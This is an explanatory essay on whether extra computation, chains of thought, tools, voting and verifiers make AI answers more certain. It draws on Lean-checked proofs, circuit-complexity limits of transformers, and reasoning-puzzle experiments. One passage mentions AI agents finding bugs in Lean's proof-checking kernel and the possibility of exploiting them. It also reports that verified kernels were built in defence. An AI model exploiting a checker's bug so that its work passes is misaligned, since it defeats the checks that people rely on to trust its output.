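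Maier notes that people announce proofs of the Riemann hypothesis every year and that almost all are wrong. This claimed proof looked especially hard to judge because it was 17 million lines of Lean with no accompanying paper. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

It took a day to settle whether the proof was correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it on 21 November in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code, and two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly the statement in Mathlib. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. One checked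 the whole proof in less than 28 minutes, according to Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Proof checkers can have bugs too, and this was a reasonable worry in 2026, when AI agents became very good at finding bugs in software, including Lean's kernel. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), describes the response in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. Claude, under close human supervision, wrote a new checker called con-leche and a proof that it never accepts a contradiction, provided that ordinary set theory is consistent. A bug in the compiler that turns con-leche into a working program could still cause an error, so the developers also produced a version in a second language, Rust, whose compiler is very unlikely to have the same bug. Both versions accepted the Riemann proof. Breitner (2026), who supervised the work and recounts it in *Riemann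 con leche*, had not seen any AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had asked it to.

On 25 November, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran it through six kernels, all of which accepted it.

The checks removed the doubt about whether the hypothesis is true, but they do not explain why it is true. Rubinstein has been writing a guide to the proof for human readers with the help of three AI systems. The 22 November draft is 265 pages long and still rests on thirteen assumptions it does not prove, because the full arguments exist only in Lean. Settling the question also took human guidance, in addition to a model and a computer. Torres cites a *Quanta* report that Alpöge had guided Claude through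 months of repeated work.

### 722 manuscripts

OpenAI used far less human guidance for the results it released on 6 October 2026 in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. An unreleased model wrote 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems, mostly from a single prompt each. The Free Press Journal reported in *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* that the model tried about 4,000 problems and that most results took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing.

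OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction on which the other two depended, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). About 45% of the 722 manuscripts came with some Lean code, but these three had none. OpenAI had warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues", and the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a selection on the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website, repeats the warning.

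Three withdrawals in 722 is a low rate, though a day is too short to find every error. Whether a machine has checked a manuscript's main result matters more to a reader than how hard the problem was. A very long argument that a machine has checked can be more certain than a short one that only its author has read.

### Falling prices

The optimistic view is stronger if computation keeps getting cheaper. Suppose the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls tenfold every year. A score that costs $100 to reach today would then cost $10 in a year and $1 in two years.

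If "irreducible" means that a dollar of computation can't remove the uncertainty, much of the uncertainty that is irreducible now would soon be reducible if prices kept falling at that rate. But the price of a given score can only fall once some model has reached that score, so cheaper computation lowers the price only of answers that some model can already produce.

### Errors that a tool does not catch

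A tool runs whatever program the model writes. If the model wrongly counts 2100 as a leap year in the weekday question, its program may make the same mistake and give Monday on every run. The user then sees a wrong answer that looks more trustworthy than a guess because it was computed.

Cheng and colleagues report an example in which a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters worked through a counting problem in prose and got 75.625, which cannot be a count. It then wrote a single program to check the result, but the program used the same faulty assumptions and rounded down to a whole number, so the model answered 75. The correct answer was 88. The version that Cheng and colleagues had trained to use Python throughout its reasoning, feeding each result into the next step, got it right.

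Offering the tool can even lower a model's score. Without Python, the same untrained model scored 66.0% on BeyondAIME, a harder set of competition problems. When Cheng and colleagues made Python available, its score fell to 58.0%, although it made virtually no tool calls. Lin and Xu assume in their proofs that a model can always ignore a tool and do as well as before. This is possible in principle, but the prompt that offers the tool can change how the model behaves.

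Better training can fix such habits, but it cannot help much when the model has misunderstood what the user wants, because the program may then correctly solve a different problem.

Proof checkers have the same weakness, since they certify only the statement they are given. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on the Xena blog, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard shows two lines of Lean that look like Fermat's Last Theorem, stating that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. The code still compiles, because compiling a statement does not require a proof of it. People would discover this error when nobody could prove the theorem. An error that made the theorem too easy would be worse, because a proof of it would pass every check.

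Buzzard also found that for around 38 of OpenAI's 290 theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main result. OpenAI never claimed that it did. One manuscript contains a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper, so the code does not establish the conjecture. A reader who sees only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily think that a computer had checked the whole conjecture.

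This problem hardly arose for the Riemann hypothesis, because the statement is short and experts had vetted it in advance. The company Axiom has a machine-checked proof of a theorem with a much longer statement, the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. That statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library that AI wrote. When Buzzard published the post, he had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups on the list. He thought the best evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's system had proved it.

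Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, accept that AI "has become remarkably good at proving theorems", but they fear that a rush to formalize everything could do lasting damage. They are writing about mathematics, where a question usually has a precise statement, whereas the doctor's question about two drugs has none until she decides what "better" means.

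### Which problems will yield

OpenAI's model produced a published result for about 9% of the 4,000 problems it tried, which is a remarkable success rate for research problems. On the more than 3,600 others, it produced nothing that OpenAI chose to release. Nobody could have predicted which problems would be in which group.

Progress on the Riemann hypothesis was just as hard to predict. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had reported that Claude tried and failed to resolve it, but produced a different new result in the process. Someone judging from that attempt might reasonably have concluded that the hypothesis was beyond current models, and would have been wrong within months.

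This unpredictability is a reason to distrust claims that a hard question's uncertainty is irreducible, since several such questions have been answered with more computing and better models. It also means that a user can't count on more computing to produce an answer. The amount of computing needed for a long division is known in advance, but three hours of computing on an open conjecture may produce a proof or nothing. If it produces nothing, the user can't tell whether the answer was another hour away or out of reach.

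## Does the limit on a single forward pass bind a model that can reason and use tools?

A language model does the same amount of computation on an easy prompt as on a hard one of the same length. In *Hallucination Stations*, Sikka and Sikka (2025) found that one forward pass of Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, takes 109,243,372,873 arithmetic operations for any 17-token prompt, whether it asks about renewable energy or poses an algebra problem. They conclude that a model cannot correctly carry out any task that needs more computation than its basic operation provides, and that agents face the same limit. If they are right, some questions with a definite answer would stay uncertain however long a model reasoned.

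### What one pass can compute

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which have a fixed number of layers. Each layer processes every token at once, and attention lets each token draw on information from earlier ones. A longer text gives each layer more to do but does not add layers. One pass can therefore do a lot of work in parallel, but only a limited number of steps that each depend on the one before.

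Computer scientists describe this kind of computation with circuits, which are networks of simple gates. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, and a majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of them are. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. The class TC0 contains the problems that can be solved by circuits of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates whose depth does not grow with the length of the input. The number of gates can grow at most polynomially with that length.

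Take the problem of deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. Someone reading from left to right would switch between "odd" and "even" at every one, so a string of n bits would take n steps in sequence. A TC0 circuit does it in parallel:

1. One layer tests, for every number k from 1 to n at once, whether at least k of the bits are ones. (A majority gate with some extra constant inputs can do this.)
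2. The next layers find the k for which the test succeeds while the test for k + 1 fails. This k is the number of ones.
3. A final gate outputs 1 if that k is odd.

The circuit has the same few layers for ten bits as for ten million. Long multiplication and division also have circuits of this kind.

A transformer probably cannot follow a ball under five cups through a long list of swaps in a single forward pass, because the effect of each swap depends on where the earlier ones left the ball. This is an example of simulating a finite-state machine. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) lists that task as too sequential for a transformer that answers immediately, along with finding out whether any route leads from one place to another through a network of one-way streets. Merrill and Sabharwal had proved earlier that transformers that answer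 immediately can only solve problems in TC0.

Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, explain that proofs of this kind work by replacing each part of each layer with a small circuit and joining the circuits together. Because the number of layers is fixed, the depth of the combined circuit is fixed too. The circuit needs majority gates because attention averages numbers from many positions. The result assumes that the precision of the network's numbers grows with the logarithm of the text's length, which is enough to count positions. If the precision is fixed, the transformer can only solve problems in AC0, a smaller class whose circuits have no majority gates.

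Nobody has proved that the cup problem lies outside TC0, so the limit may not apply to it. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that it is still open whether TC0 contains every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time. The limit also concerns inputs of growing length, so it does not rule out a network that follows ten swaps in one pass. These results do not describe what a network learns in training, so a particular model may be unable to find the weekday of 1 March 2150 in a single pass, even though the results allow it.

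### What each extra token adds

A model that writes out its reasoning can follow the ball by recording its position after every swap. Each pass then only has to read the last position and the next swap.

Merrill and Sabharwal prove a general version of this by making a transformer imitate a Turing machine, an imaginary computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time on a long tape. The transformer writes one token for each step of the machine, recording the symbol written and the direction in which the machine moved. It has no tape, so before each step it must work out which symbol the machine would now be reading. As Kolaitis and Sengupta summarize the method, it does this in three stages:

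1. It adds up all the moves so far, which gives the machine's current position.
2. It finds the most recent step at which the machine was in the same position.
3. It reads off the symbol that the machine wrote there.

Attention can do all this in one pass, so t tokens of reasoning are enough to simulate t steps of the machine. The table shows how the range of problems a transformer can solve grows with the amount of reasoning.

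| Tokens of reasoning, for an input of length n | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to log n | Little or nothing more |
| Proportional to n | Any problem for a finite-state machine, such as the five cups |
| Proportional to n² | Whether a route exists through one-way streets |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |
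| Unlimited | Anything that a Turing machine can compute |

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) similarly shows that a transformer with T tokens of reasoning can reproduce any circuit of T gates, for polynomial T, even with fixed-precision numbers. Merrill and Sabharwal's constructions use a simplified form of attention, but Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2026 proof by Jiang and co-authors that transformers with the commonly used softmax attention can also simulate any Turing machine.

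The extra tokens add this power because they carry intermediate results. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes an experiment at New York University in which strings of dots worked in place of a readable chain of thought. Dots let a network compute at more positions in parallel, but a later pass can't read a result from them. A model that writes a polynomial number of dots in effect makes one pass over a longer text, so it still can't solve anything outside TC0.

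The longer chains of thought in the table can take a great deal of computation. If a description of a street network takes 10,000 tokens, a chain of thought proportional to n² could run to 100 million tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge that a polynomial number of passes through a large transformer is "likely intractable in practice".

### One network and texts of any length

These proofs let the precision of the network's numbers grow with the length of the text, but a real network stores its numbers with a fixed number of digits. In *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (September 2026), Qiao, Yu and colleagues prove that a single network with fixed precision can't handle inputs of every length, even if it writes out its reasoning.

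The main example is arithmetic. In the sum 1 + 1 + 1 + …, every further "+ 1" changes the answer. But if a network stores its numbers with a fixed number of digits, the numbers that mark each token's position eventually repeat, and some of the weights attention gives to individual tokens round down to zero. A fixed network must therefore get some sufficiently long sums wrong.

More digits do not fully solve the problem, because attention averages over the whole text and each token's influence shrinks as the text grows. For a network with L layers and a text of n tokens, Qiao and colleagues prove that changing one token before the last changes the output scores by at most

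C × (ln n)ᴸ⁻¹ / n

where C depends only on the network. With two layers, going from a thousand tokens to a million makes this bound 500 times smaller. Changing one digit in a very long sum changes the correct answer, but it barely changes the scores from which the software picks the next token. The network therefore can't always give the right token a clear lead, and random sampling may pick a wrong one.

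Qiao and colleagues leave open whether a network with unlimited precision could do everything a Turing machine can if it needed no such lead. They also cite a proof by Li and Wang that transformers of constant size can simulate any Turing machine under different assumptions. The answer depends on details of the mathematical model, and all of these results concern texts of unlimited length, whereas any text a user writes is finite.

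Qiao and colleagues' result for agents is simpler. Their agent stores its intermediate work in external memory and runs in a loop. In each cycle, one transformer selects the next step or ends the loop, another carries out the step, and simple tools read from the memory and write the result back. Each cycle reproduces one step of a Turing machine, so given enough memory and time, the agent can compute anything that any computer can, even though its transformers have fixed precision.

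They also compared the two designs on 1,300 arithmetic expressions with between 1 and 30 operators. A single model had to answer in one reply but could include any reasoning in it. The agent used the same model to choose an operation and then to carry it out, and its tools only copied numbers in and out of memory. With 30 operators, the agent was more accurate than the single model by 23 percentage points for Llama3.1-8B, 18 for Qwen3-8B and 35 for GLM4.5-air.

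Across all expression lengths, GLM4.5-air made 341 mathematical errors alone and 126 as an agent, but the agent gave 90 replies that were cut off or in the wrong format, compared with 11 for the single model. On short expressions the agent sometimes did no better than the single model, or did worse, because each extra call could fail. The theorem is about unlimited lengths, so it can't explain the single model's errors on expressions with 30 operators. The experiment supports the advice to work in small steps and store the results, though a calculator would have done better than the agent.

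### The claim that agents cannot be reliable

*Hallucination Stations*, by Vishal Sikka and Varin Sikka, appeared in July 2025 and drew little attention until WIRED featured it in January 2026. Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP, told WIRED about AI agents, "There is no way they can be reliable" (quoted in Landymore, *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds*).

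1. A model processes a prompt of N tokens in about N² × d operations, where d is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token.
2. In 1965 Hartmanis and Stearns proved the time-hierarchy theorem, which states that some problems are solvable within a larger time limit but not within a sufficiently smaller one.
3. Many practical tasks take more than N² × d operations.
4. Therefore, if a prompt contains a task of size n (smaller than N) that takes time n³ or more, a model or an agent based on one "will unavoidably hallucinate".

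The first step gives the amount of computation in one pass, but the theorem is about the whole response. In yonkeltron's forum thread on *Hallucination Stations*, the user hwayne compares this reasoning to arguing that a processor cannot sort a list because it does only a fixed amount of work per clock cycle. A model that writes 10,000 tokens makes about 10,000 passes. Sikka and Sikka describe each token as the result of a separate calculation, but they do not add up the calculations.

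Counting operations does not establish the limit even for a single pass. One of the paper's examples is multiplying two n-by-n matrices, which takes n³ multiplications by the schoolbook method, or a million when n is 100. Two matrices of that size have 20,000 entries, so the prompt has at least 20,000 tokens, and the square of the number of tokens, N², is at least 400 million. The gap is wider for larger matrices. Counting operations therefore cannot prove that a model is unable to multiply matrices in one pass, though it may still be unable to, since it might not use its operations for that purpose.

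Hartmanis and Stearns's time-hierarchy theorem establishes that some hard problems exist, but not that a task is hard whenever the obvious method is slow. Sikka and Sikka's first example is to list every string of k tokens from a set of n, which takes at least nᵏ steps because the list has nᵏ entries. They say the same holds for any variant of the task, such as counting the strings, but the count is nᵏ, which a model can calculate without listing them. For two tokens and strings of length 20, it can double 1 twenty times to get 1,048,576.

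Sikka and Sikka also call a correct answer a "hallucination" if the model did not properly carry out the task that leads to it. By that definition, more tasks produce hallucinations, but a user who wanted to know the answer would have no reason to object to a correct one.

The extension to agents is the weakest step. An agent with a code interpreter can write a short program to multiply matrices and run it on an ordinary processor, where the N² × d limit does not apply. Sikka and Sikka acknowledge that several models working together can do more than a single model, and they mention ongoing work on combining models with more rigorous methods. Landymore quotes Vishal Sikka conceding that "you can build components around LLMs that overcome those limitations". An agent is largely made of such components, so the concession contradicts the theorem's claim about agents.

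### Checking the shortest route

Sikka and Sikka also argue that one agent can't check another's work, because checking is often harder than the task itself. Their example is the travelling-salesperson problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. For twenty cities, there are 19!/2 possible round trips, or about 6 × 10¹⁶. They say an agent that isn't allowed to use "precomputed bounds, heuristics, or other approximations" must compare a proposed route with all the others to verify that it is the shortest.

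Without that condition, checking can be easy. Suppose that 20 villages lie around a lake, each 10 km by road from its two neighbours and farther from all the rest. Any round trip uses two roads at every village, one to arrive and one to leave, and each is at least 10 km long. Over 20 villages this adds up to at least 400 km, but it counts every road twice, once at each end, so no round trip can be shorter than 200 km. The road around the lake is exactly 200 km, which proves it is the shortest without examining any other route.

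On most maps, this simple bound would be lower than the length of the best route. Specialist programs therefore use tighter bounds, which let them discard huge groups of routes at once. In 2006 a team of mathematicians used this approach to prove that a tour of 85,900 points was the shortest possible.

Even with the condition, an agent does not have to try every route. The Held-Karp method, from the 1960s, finds the best route without using bounds or approximations. Suppose a traveller leaves city A, visits B and C in either order, and then reaches D. Only the shorter of the two orders can be part of the best route, so the method discards the other. It does the same for every group of cities and every choice of last city in the group. For 20 cities this takes about 45 million comparisons, which a laptop can do in seconds.

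Hwayne objects that Sikka and Sikka confuse solving a problem with checking a solution, since a problem may take exponential time to solve and only polynomial time to check. This is true of many problems. For example, checking that a route is shorter than 500 km is quick, however hard the route was to find. But no known method can quickly prove, for every map, that no shorter route exists. Sikka and Sikka chose a hard example, although they greatly overstated the work it takes.

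### What remains of the argument

Sikka and Sikka do not think reasoning models escape the limit. One of their two reasons is that the basic operation is the same, and a single reasoning step may need more computation than that operation provides. But a model can split a large step into smaller ones, and Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem shows that a polynomial number of forward passes is enough for any problem a computer can solve in polynomial time.

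Their other reason, that models have far too few tokens for many complex tasks, is correct. The Held–Karp method's 45 million comparisons would not fit in a million-token chain of thought, but a short program can perform them.

Some tasks take too long even with code. The Held–Karp method needs about 5 × 10²⁰ comparisons to find the shortest route through 60 cities, which would take more than 15,000 years at a billion per second. A program that uses bounds might still find the route quickly, but it is not guaranteed to do so on every map. The remaining uncertainty then comes from the problem and the available computing time, and a person with the same computer would face it too.

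### The Tower of Hanoi

Sikka and Sikka support their view of reasoning models with an experiment from Apple. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested models on puzzles that can be made harder by adding one piece at a time. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player must move a stack of different-sized disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one.

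The solver must move all the other disks to the middle peg before moving the largest disk, then move them again onto it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one. The shortest solution for n disks has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks, 1,023 for ten and 1,048,575 for twenty.

Shojaee and colleagues asked for the complete list of moves and checked each one with a simulator. The models could reason at length but could not use tools. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning turned on, was almost always right with five disks. The reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and beyond that their accuracy fell to around zero. Near that point they began to write less reasoning, although most still had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution method in the prompt, so that the models only had to follow it, made almost no difference. Shojaee and colleagues took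 this as a sign of "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

A sharp fall in accuracy does not by itself show that a model has reached such a barrier, because a small, steady error rate is enough to cause one when the number of moves roughly doubles with each added disk. If a model gets 99% of moves right and its errors are independent, it will solve five disks about 73% of the time, seven disks 28%, eight disks 8%, and ten disks about once in 30,000 attempts.

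But it does not explain all of the results. Claude sometimes got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but made its first mistake before move 50 with twelve. When Shojaee and colleagues turned off random sampling for DeepSeek-R1, the model failed slightly earlier, at eight disks instead of nine, so random slips in choosing tokens were not the main cause.

### Replies to the Apple paper

Lawsen (2025) blames the design of the experiment in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written largely by the model Claude Opus. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for the solution with 12 or at most 13 disks. In another person's replication, a model stopped early and wrote that it did so "to avoid making this too long". In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, Willison also thought that models were running out of output tokens.

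Lawsen also found an error in a second puzzle, in which pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a boat. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, but the original paper counted the models' answers to those cases as failures.

Lawsen then asked several models to write a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, rather than list the moves themselves. They did so with "very high accuracy" in fewer than 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran too few trials to measure accuracy precisely. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, similarly attribute the collapse to an "agentic gap" rather than to an intrinsic limit on reasoning.

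Shojaee and colleagues revised their paper in response, dropping the Tower of Hanoi with more than 12 disks and the river crossings with six or more pairs. But they point out that the models failed long before they reached the token limit. With eight disks, which take 255 moves, the first wrong move typically came at around move 40. In the river crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves, Claude made only about four valid moves. Lawsen accepts that the collapse came well before the limit and suggests that the models cut their answers short. That could explain an incomplete list of moves, but not an illegal move in the middle of one.

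Shojaee and colleagues reply that they excluded tools because they wanted to test reasoning, just as a mathematics exam might require students to integrate by hand although software could do it instantly. That is a fair reason for the design, but it limits what follows from the results. The models they tested, which date from early 2025 and are now obsolete, could not reliably carry out several hundred dependent moves in one continuous text. The answer was not uncertain for a model that could write and run a short program.

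### A million moves without an error

A few months later, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the 20-disk version of the puzzle without letting the model use a program to find the moves. Their system, MAKER, made all 1,048,575 moves correctly using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without special training for long reasoning.

MAKER uses separate calls to the model for each move. Each call gives the model the rules, the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, but not the rest of the history. The model returns the next move and the resulting position. Ordinary software then passes the new position to the next call, much as the outside memory does in Qiao and colleagues' agent.

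The system samples several answers for each move and accepts one when it is k votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability p and all its errors agree on the same wrong answer, which is the worst case, the vote picks the right one with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

If each sample is correct with probability p = 0.999, taking one sample per move would produce about a thousand errors on average over a million moves, so a flawless run is practically impossible. With a required lead of k = 3 votes, which Meyerson and colleagues used, the chance of a wrong vote falls to about one in a billion per move, and the whole solution has about a 99.9% chance of being correct. If p is only 0.99, k = 3 gives about a 34% chance of success, but k = 4 raises it to about 99%. The necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so even very long tasks need few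 extra votes.

Voting on longer stretches would cost much more, because two samples of a long stretch rarely agree on every move. By Meyerson and colleagues' formula, the cost at p = 0.999 would be more than 10,000 times as high if each call produced 10,000 moves.

They also discarded any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. Such answers were wrong more often, and repairing their format instead of discarding them led to more cases where two samples for the same move were both wrong. In a test on 10,000 randomly chosen moves, two independent runs never failed on the same move. In the full solution, a few moves were unusually difficult for no apparent reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting.

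A few lines of code can solve the Tower of Hanoi with much less computation than this method, as Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge. They were testing whether a model that makes occasional errors can reliably carry out a very long task, and they found that it can under certain conditions.

People must first divide the task into steps small enough for one call, and the current state must contain everything the next step needs. For the Tower of Hanoi, that state is a short list of which disks are on which pegs. Meyerson and colleagues also put the strategy in the prompt, so the model only had to follow it. Shojaee and colleagues' models were given the method too and still failed, which suggests that the separate calls and the voting explain why Meyerson's model succeeded.

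The right answer must also be the most likely one at every step, and repeated samples must not keep making the same error. If the model usually chose the wrong move in even one of the million positions, the solution would fail. Finally, the software must be able to tell when two answers agree, which is easy for a move such as "disk 3 from the first peg to the second" but harder for two paragraphs of advice.

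Meyerson and colleagues have begun to let models divide up tasks themselves, with promising early results on multiplying long numbers. They do not know which important problems are hard to divide this way. They distinguish steps that carry out a plan from steps that produce the idea for one, and expect that the second kind "may come with irreducible step-wise uncertainty". For example, a mathematician choosing how to attack an open problem has no list of legal moves, and the approach a model suggests most often may be the wrong one.

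## Does more computing help when nothing can check the answer?

Voting worked in MAKER because the right move was almost always the model's most common answer. On a hard question, a wrong answer may be more common than the right one, even if the right one turns up often. Drawing more samples then raises the chance that at least one is right but lowers the chance that a vote picks the right answer.

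### Ten thousand tries

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) sampled up to 10,000 answers per problem from models that are now obsolete. They tested one of these models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on 128 competition problems from the MATH dataset. Coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer among the samples, rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000.

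A user needs one answer, though, so the system has to choose which sample to return, a step called selection. Brown and colleagues tried selecting by majority vote and with reward models, networks trained to score answers. With a hundred times as much computing, the method that gained most from the extra samples improved only from 40.50% to 41.41%.

The extra samples were much more useful when a program could test them. SWE-bench Lite is a set of real software issues, each with tests that a correct fix must pass. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct resolved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt at each and 56% with 250, while the best system at the time resolved 43% with a single attempt. Sampling could also save money. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model resolved 29.6% for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per issue with Claude 3.5 Sonnet resolved 26.7% for $51.

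On the mathematics problems, Brown and colleagues needed the answer key to calculate coverage, and even then coverage overstates the models' ability. Pythia-160M, a tiny model that gave the right answer to MATH problems 0.27% of the time, reached 57% coverage with 10,000 samples. Some of those right answers were probably lucky guesses, since many of the answers are small whole numbers. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared automatic marking with marking by hand, which also catches solutions that reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. The gap between the two marks persisted however many samples the models drew, and these false positives were more common on harder benchmarks.

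### Why a vote can get worse

*When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) explains why coverage, the chance that at least one sample is right, keeps rising with more samples while selection, the ability to pick out the right answer, stalls. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 30% of the time, one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, and other wrong answers that rarely repeat the remaining 30%. The chance that ten samples all miss the right answer is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, so the right answer appears among them about 97% of the time. But a majority vote tends to pick the wrong answer that the model gives 40% of the time, and drawing more samples doesn't correct this.

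| Samples | Chance that the right answer appears | Chance that the vote picks it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 10 | 97% | 35% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 11% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | Less than 0.01% |

A vote among ten samples does slightly better than a single sample because it eliminates infrequent answers. With more samples, each answer's share of the vote gets closer to the model's underlying probability of giving it, so an answer with a 40% probability beats one with a 30% probability.

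On a benchmark, voting accuracy levels off at the share of problems where the model's most common answer is right. Bay and Yearick call this level the modal ceiling. *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) had already proved that voting converges to a limit that depends only on the model's distribution of answers.

In a vote among a model's sampled answers, the right answer wins if it gets more votes than any single wrong answer, even without a majority. If the model is right 20% of the time and its wrong answers are all different, the right answer will win a large enough vote.

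Bay and Yearick used samples that other researchers had released to measure the gap between coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, and the accuracy of voting. On GSM8K, which contains grade-school problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 100% coverage with 10,000 samples, but voting levelled off at 87%. On 500 problems from MATH, the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct reached 88% coverage with 256 samples and 45% with voting. For 43% of these problems, the right answer was among the samples but voting did not select it.

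Voting still helped, since a single sample from the small model was right only about 27% of the time. On more than half of the problems that the vote got right, most of the model's samples were wrong, but the errors were scattered across different answers, so the correct answer was still the most common. Nearly all of the improvement came from the first 64 samples.

The ceiling depends on the model as well as the questions. The larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 97% with voting on GSM8K, and current models would do better. But any model can hit a ceiling on questions that are hard for it.

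### What the effective number of samples limits

Bay and Yearick also calculate how much repeated sampling reveals about a model's accuracy. Suppose a model always solves half the problems in a benchmark and never solves the other half. One attempt at a problem shows which half it belongs to, and another 9,999 attempts add nothing. Real models are less extreme, but two attempts at the same problem still tend to succeed or fail together because some problems are easier than others. If the correlation between them is ρ, then n attempts at each problem are worth

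n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

attempts at separate problems. In the extreme example ρ is 1, so any number of attempts is worth one. If ρ is 0.5, ten attempts are worth 1.8, and no number of attempts is worth more than two. In general the limit is 1/ρ.

In Brown and colleagues' data, the correlation between attempts at the same problem (ρ) was between about 0.4 and 0.6, so 10,000 attempts at each problem gave about as much information about a model's accuracy as two independent attempts would. Testing a model on more problems is therefore a better way to measure its accuracy on a certain kind of problem than drawing more samples for each.

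This formula limits how precisely anyone can estimate accuracy. It does not determine which answer a vote chooses, and it does not mean that 10,000 answers to one question amount to only two separate attempts. Bay and Yearick compared five runs of the small Llama model and found a correlation of only about 0.0007 between attempts at the same problem, so the attempts were almost independent. The vote stopped improving because the most common answer to many problems was wrong, and perfectly independent samples would not have helped.

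### Votes among different models

If one model keeps making the same mistake, other models might outvote it, but only if they make different mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option.

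*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that agreement across independently trained models can select answers better than reward models that score each step of the reasoning. Its theory predicts that the decisive factor is how weakly the models' errors are correlated. Bay and Yearick cite a measurement by Kohli in which nine different models acted as judges. The judges' errors had an average correlation of about 0.39, which made their nine votes worth about two independent ones.

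### Verifiers that make mistakes

A verifier is anything that marks a candidate answer right or wrong, such as a test suite, a proof checker or another model. A perfect one would find the right answers that a vote discards, but most verifiers sometimes accept wrong answers and reject right ones.

Let p be the probability that a sample is right, T the probability that the verifier accepts a right answer, and F the probability that it accepts a wrong one. A sample is both right and accepted with probability pT, and both wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p)F. The share of accepted answers that are right is therefore

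pT / (pT + (1 − p)F)

Suppose the verifier accepts 90% of right answers (T = 0.9) and 10% of wrong ones (F = 0.1). If the model is right half the time, 1,000 samples contain 500 right answers and 500 wrong ones. The verifier accepts 450 of the right answers and 50 of the wrong ones, so an accepted answer is right 90% of the time. On a harder question, which the model gets right 10% of the time, the verifier accepts 90 of the 100 right answers and 90 of the 900 wrong ones, so an accepted answer is right only 50% of the time.

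The verifier adds 40 percentage points to the model's accuracy in both cases. But an answer it accepts is much less likely to be right on the harder question, because the model gives more wrong answers that the verifier could accept by mistake. If the model were right 1% of the time, an accepted answer would be right about 8% of the time.

Drawing more samples makes the verifier more likely to accept at least one, but it doesn't change the share of accepted answers that are right. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives an exact formula for a system that returns a random accepted answer, or nothing if the verifier rejects them all. With N independent samples, the chance of returning a right answer is the ceiling above multiplied by 1 − (1 − s)ᴺ, where s is the chance that the verifier accepts a sample. On the harder question, s is 0.18 and the ceiling is 50%, so the system returns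 a right answer 9% of the time with one sample and 43% with ten.

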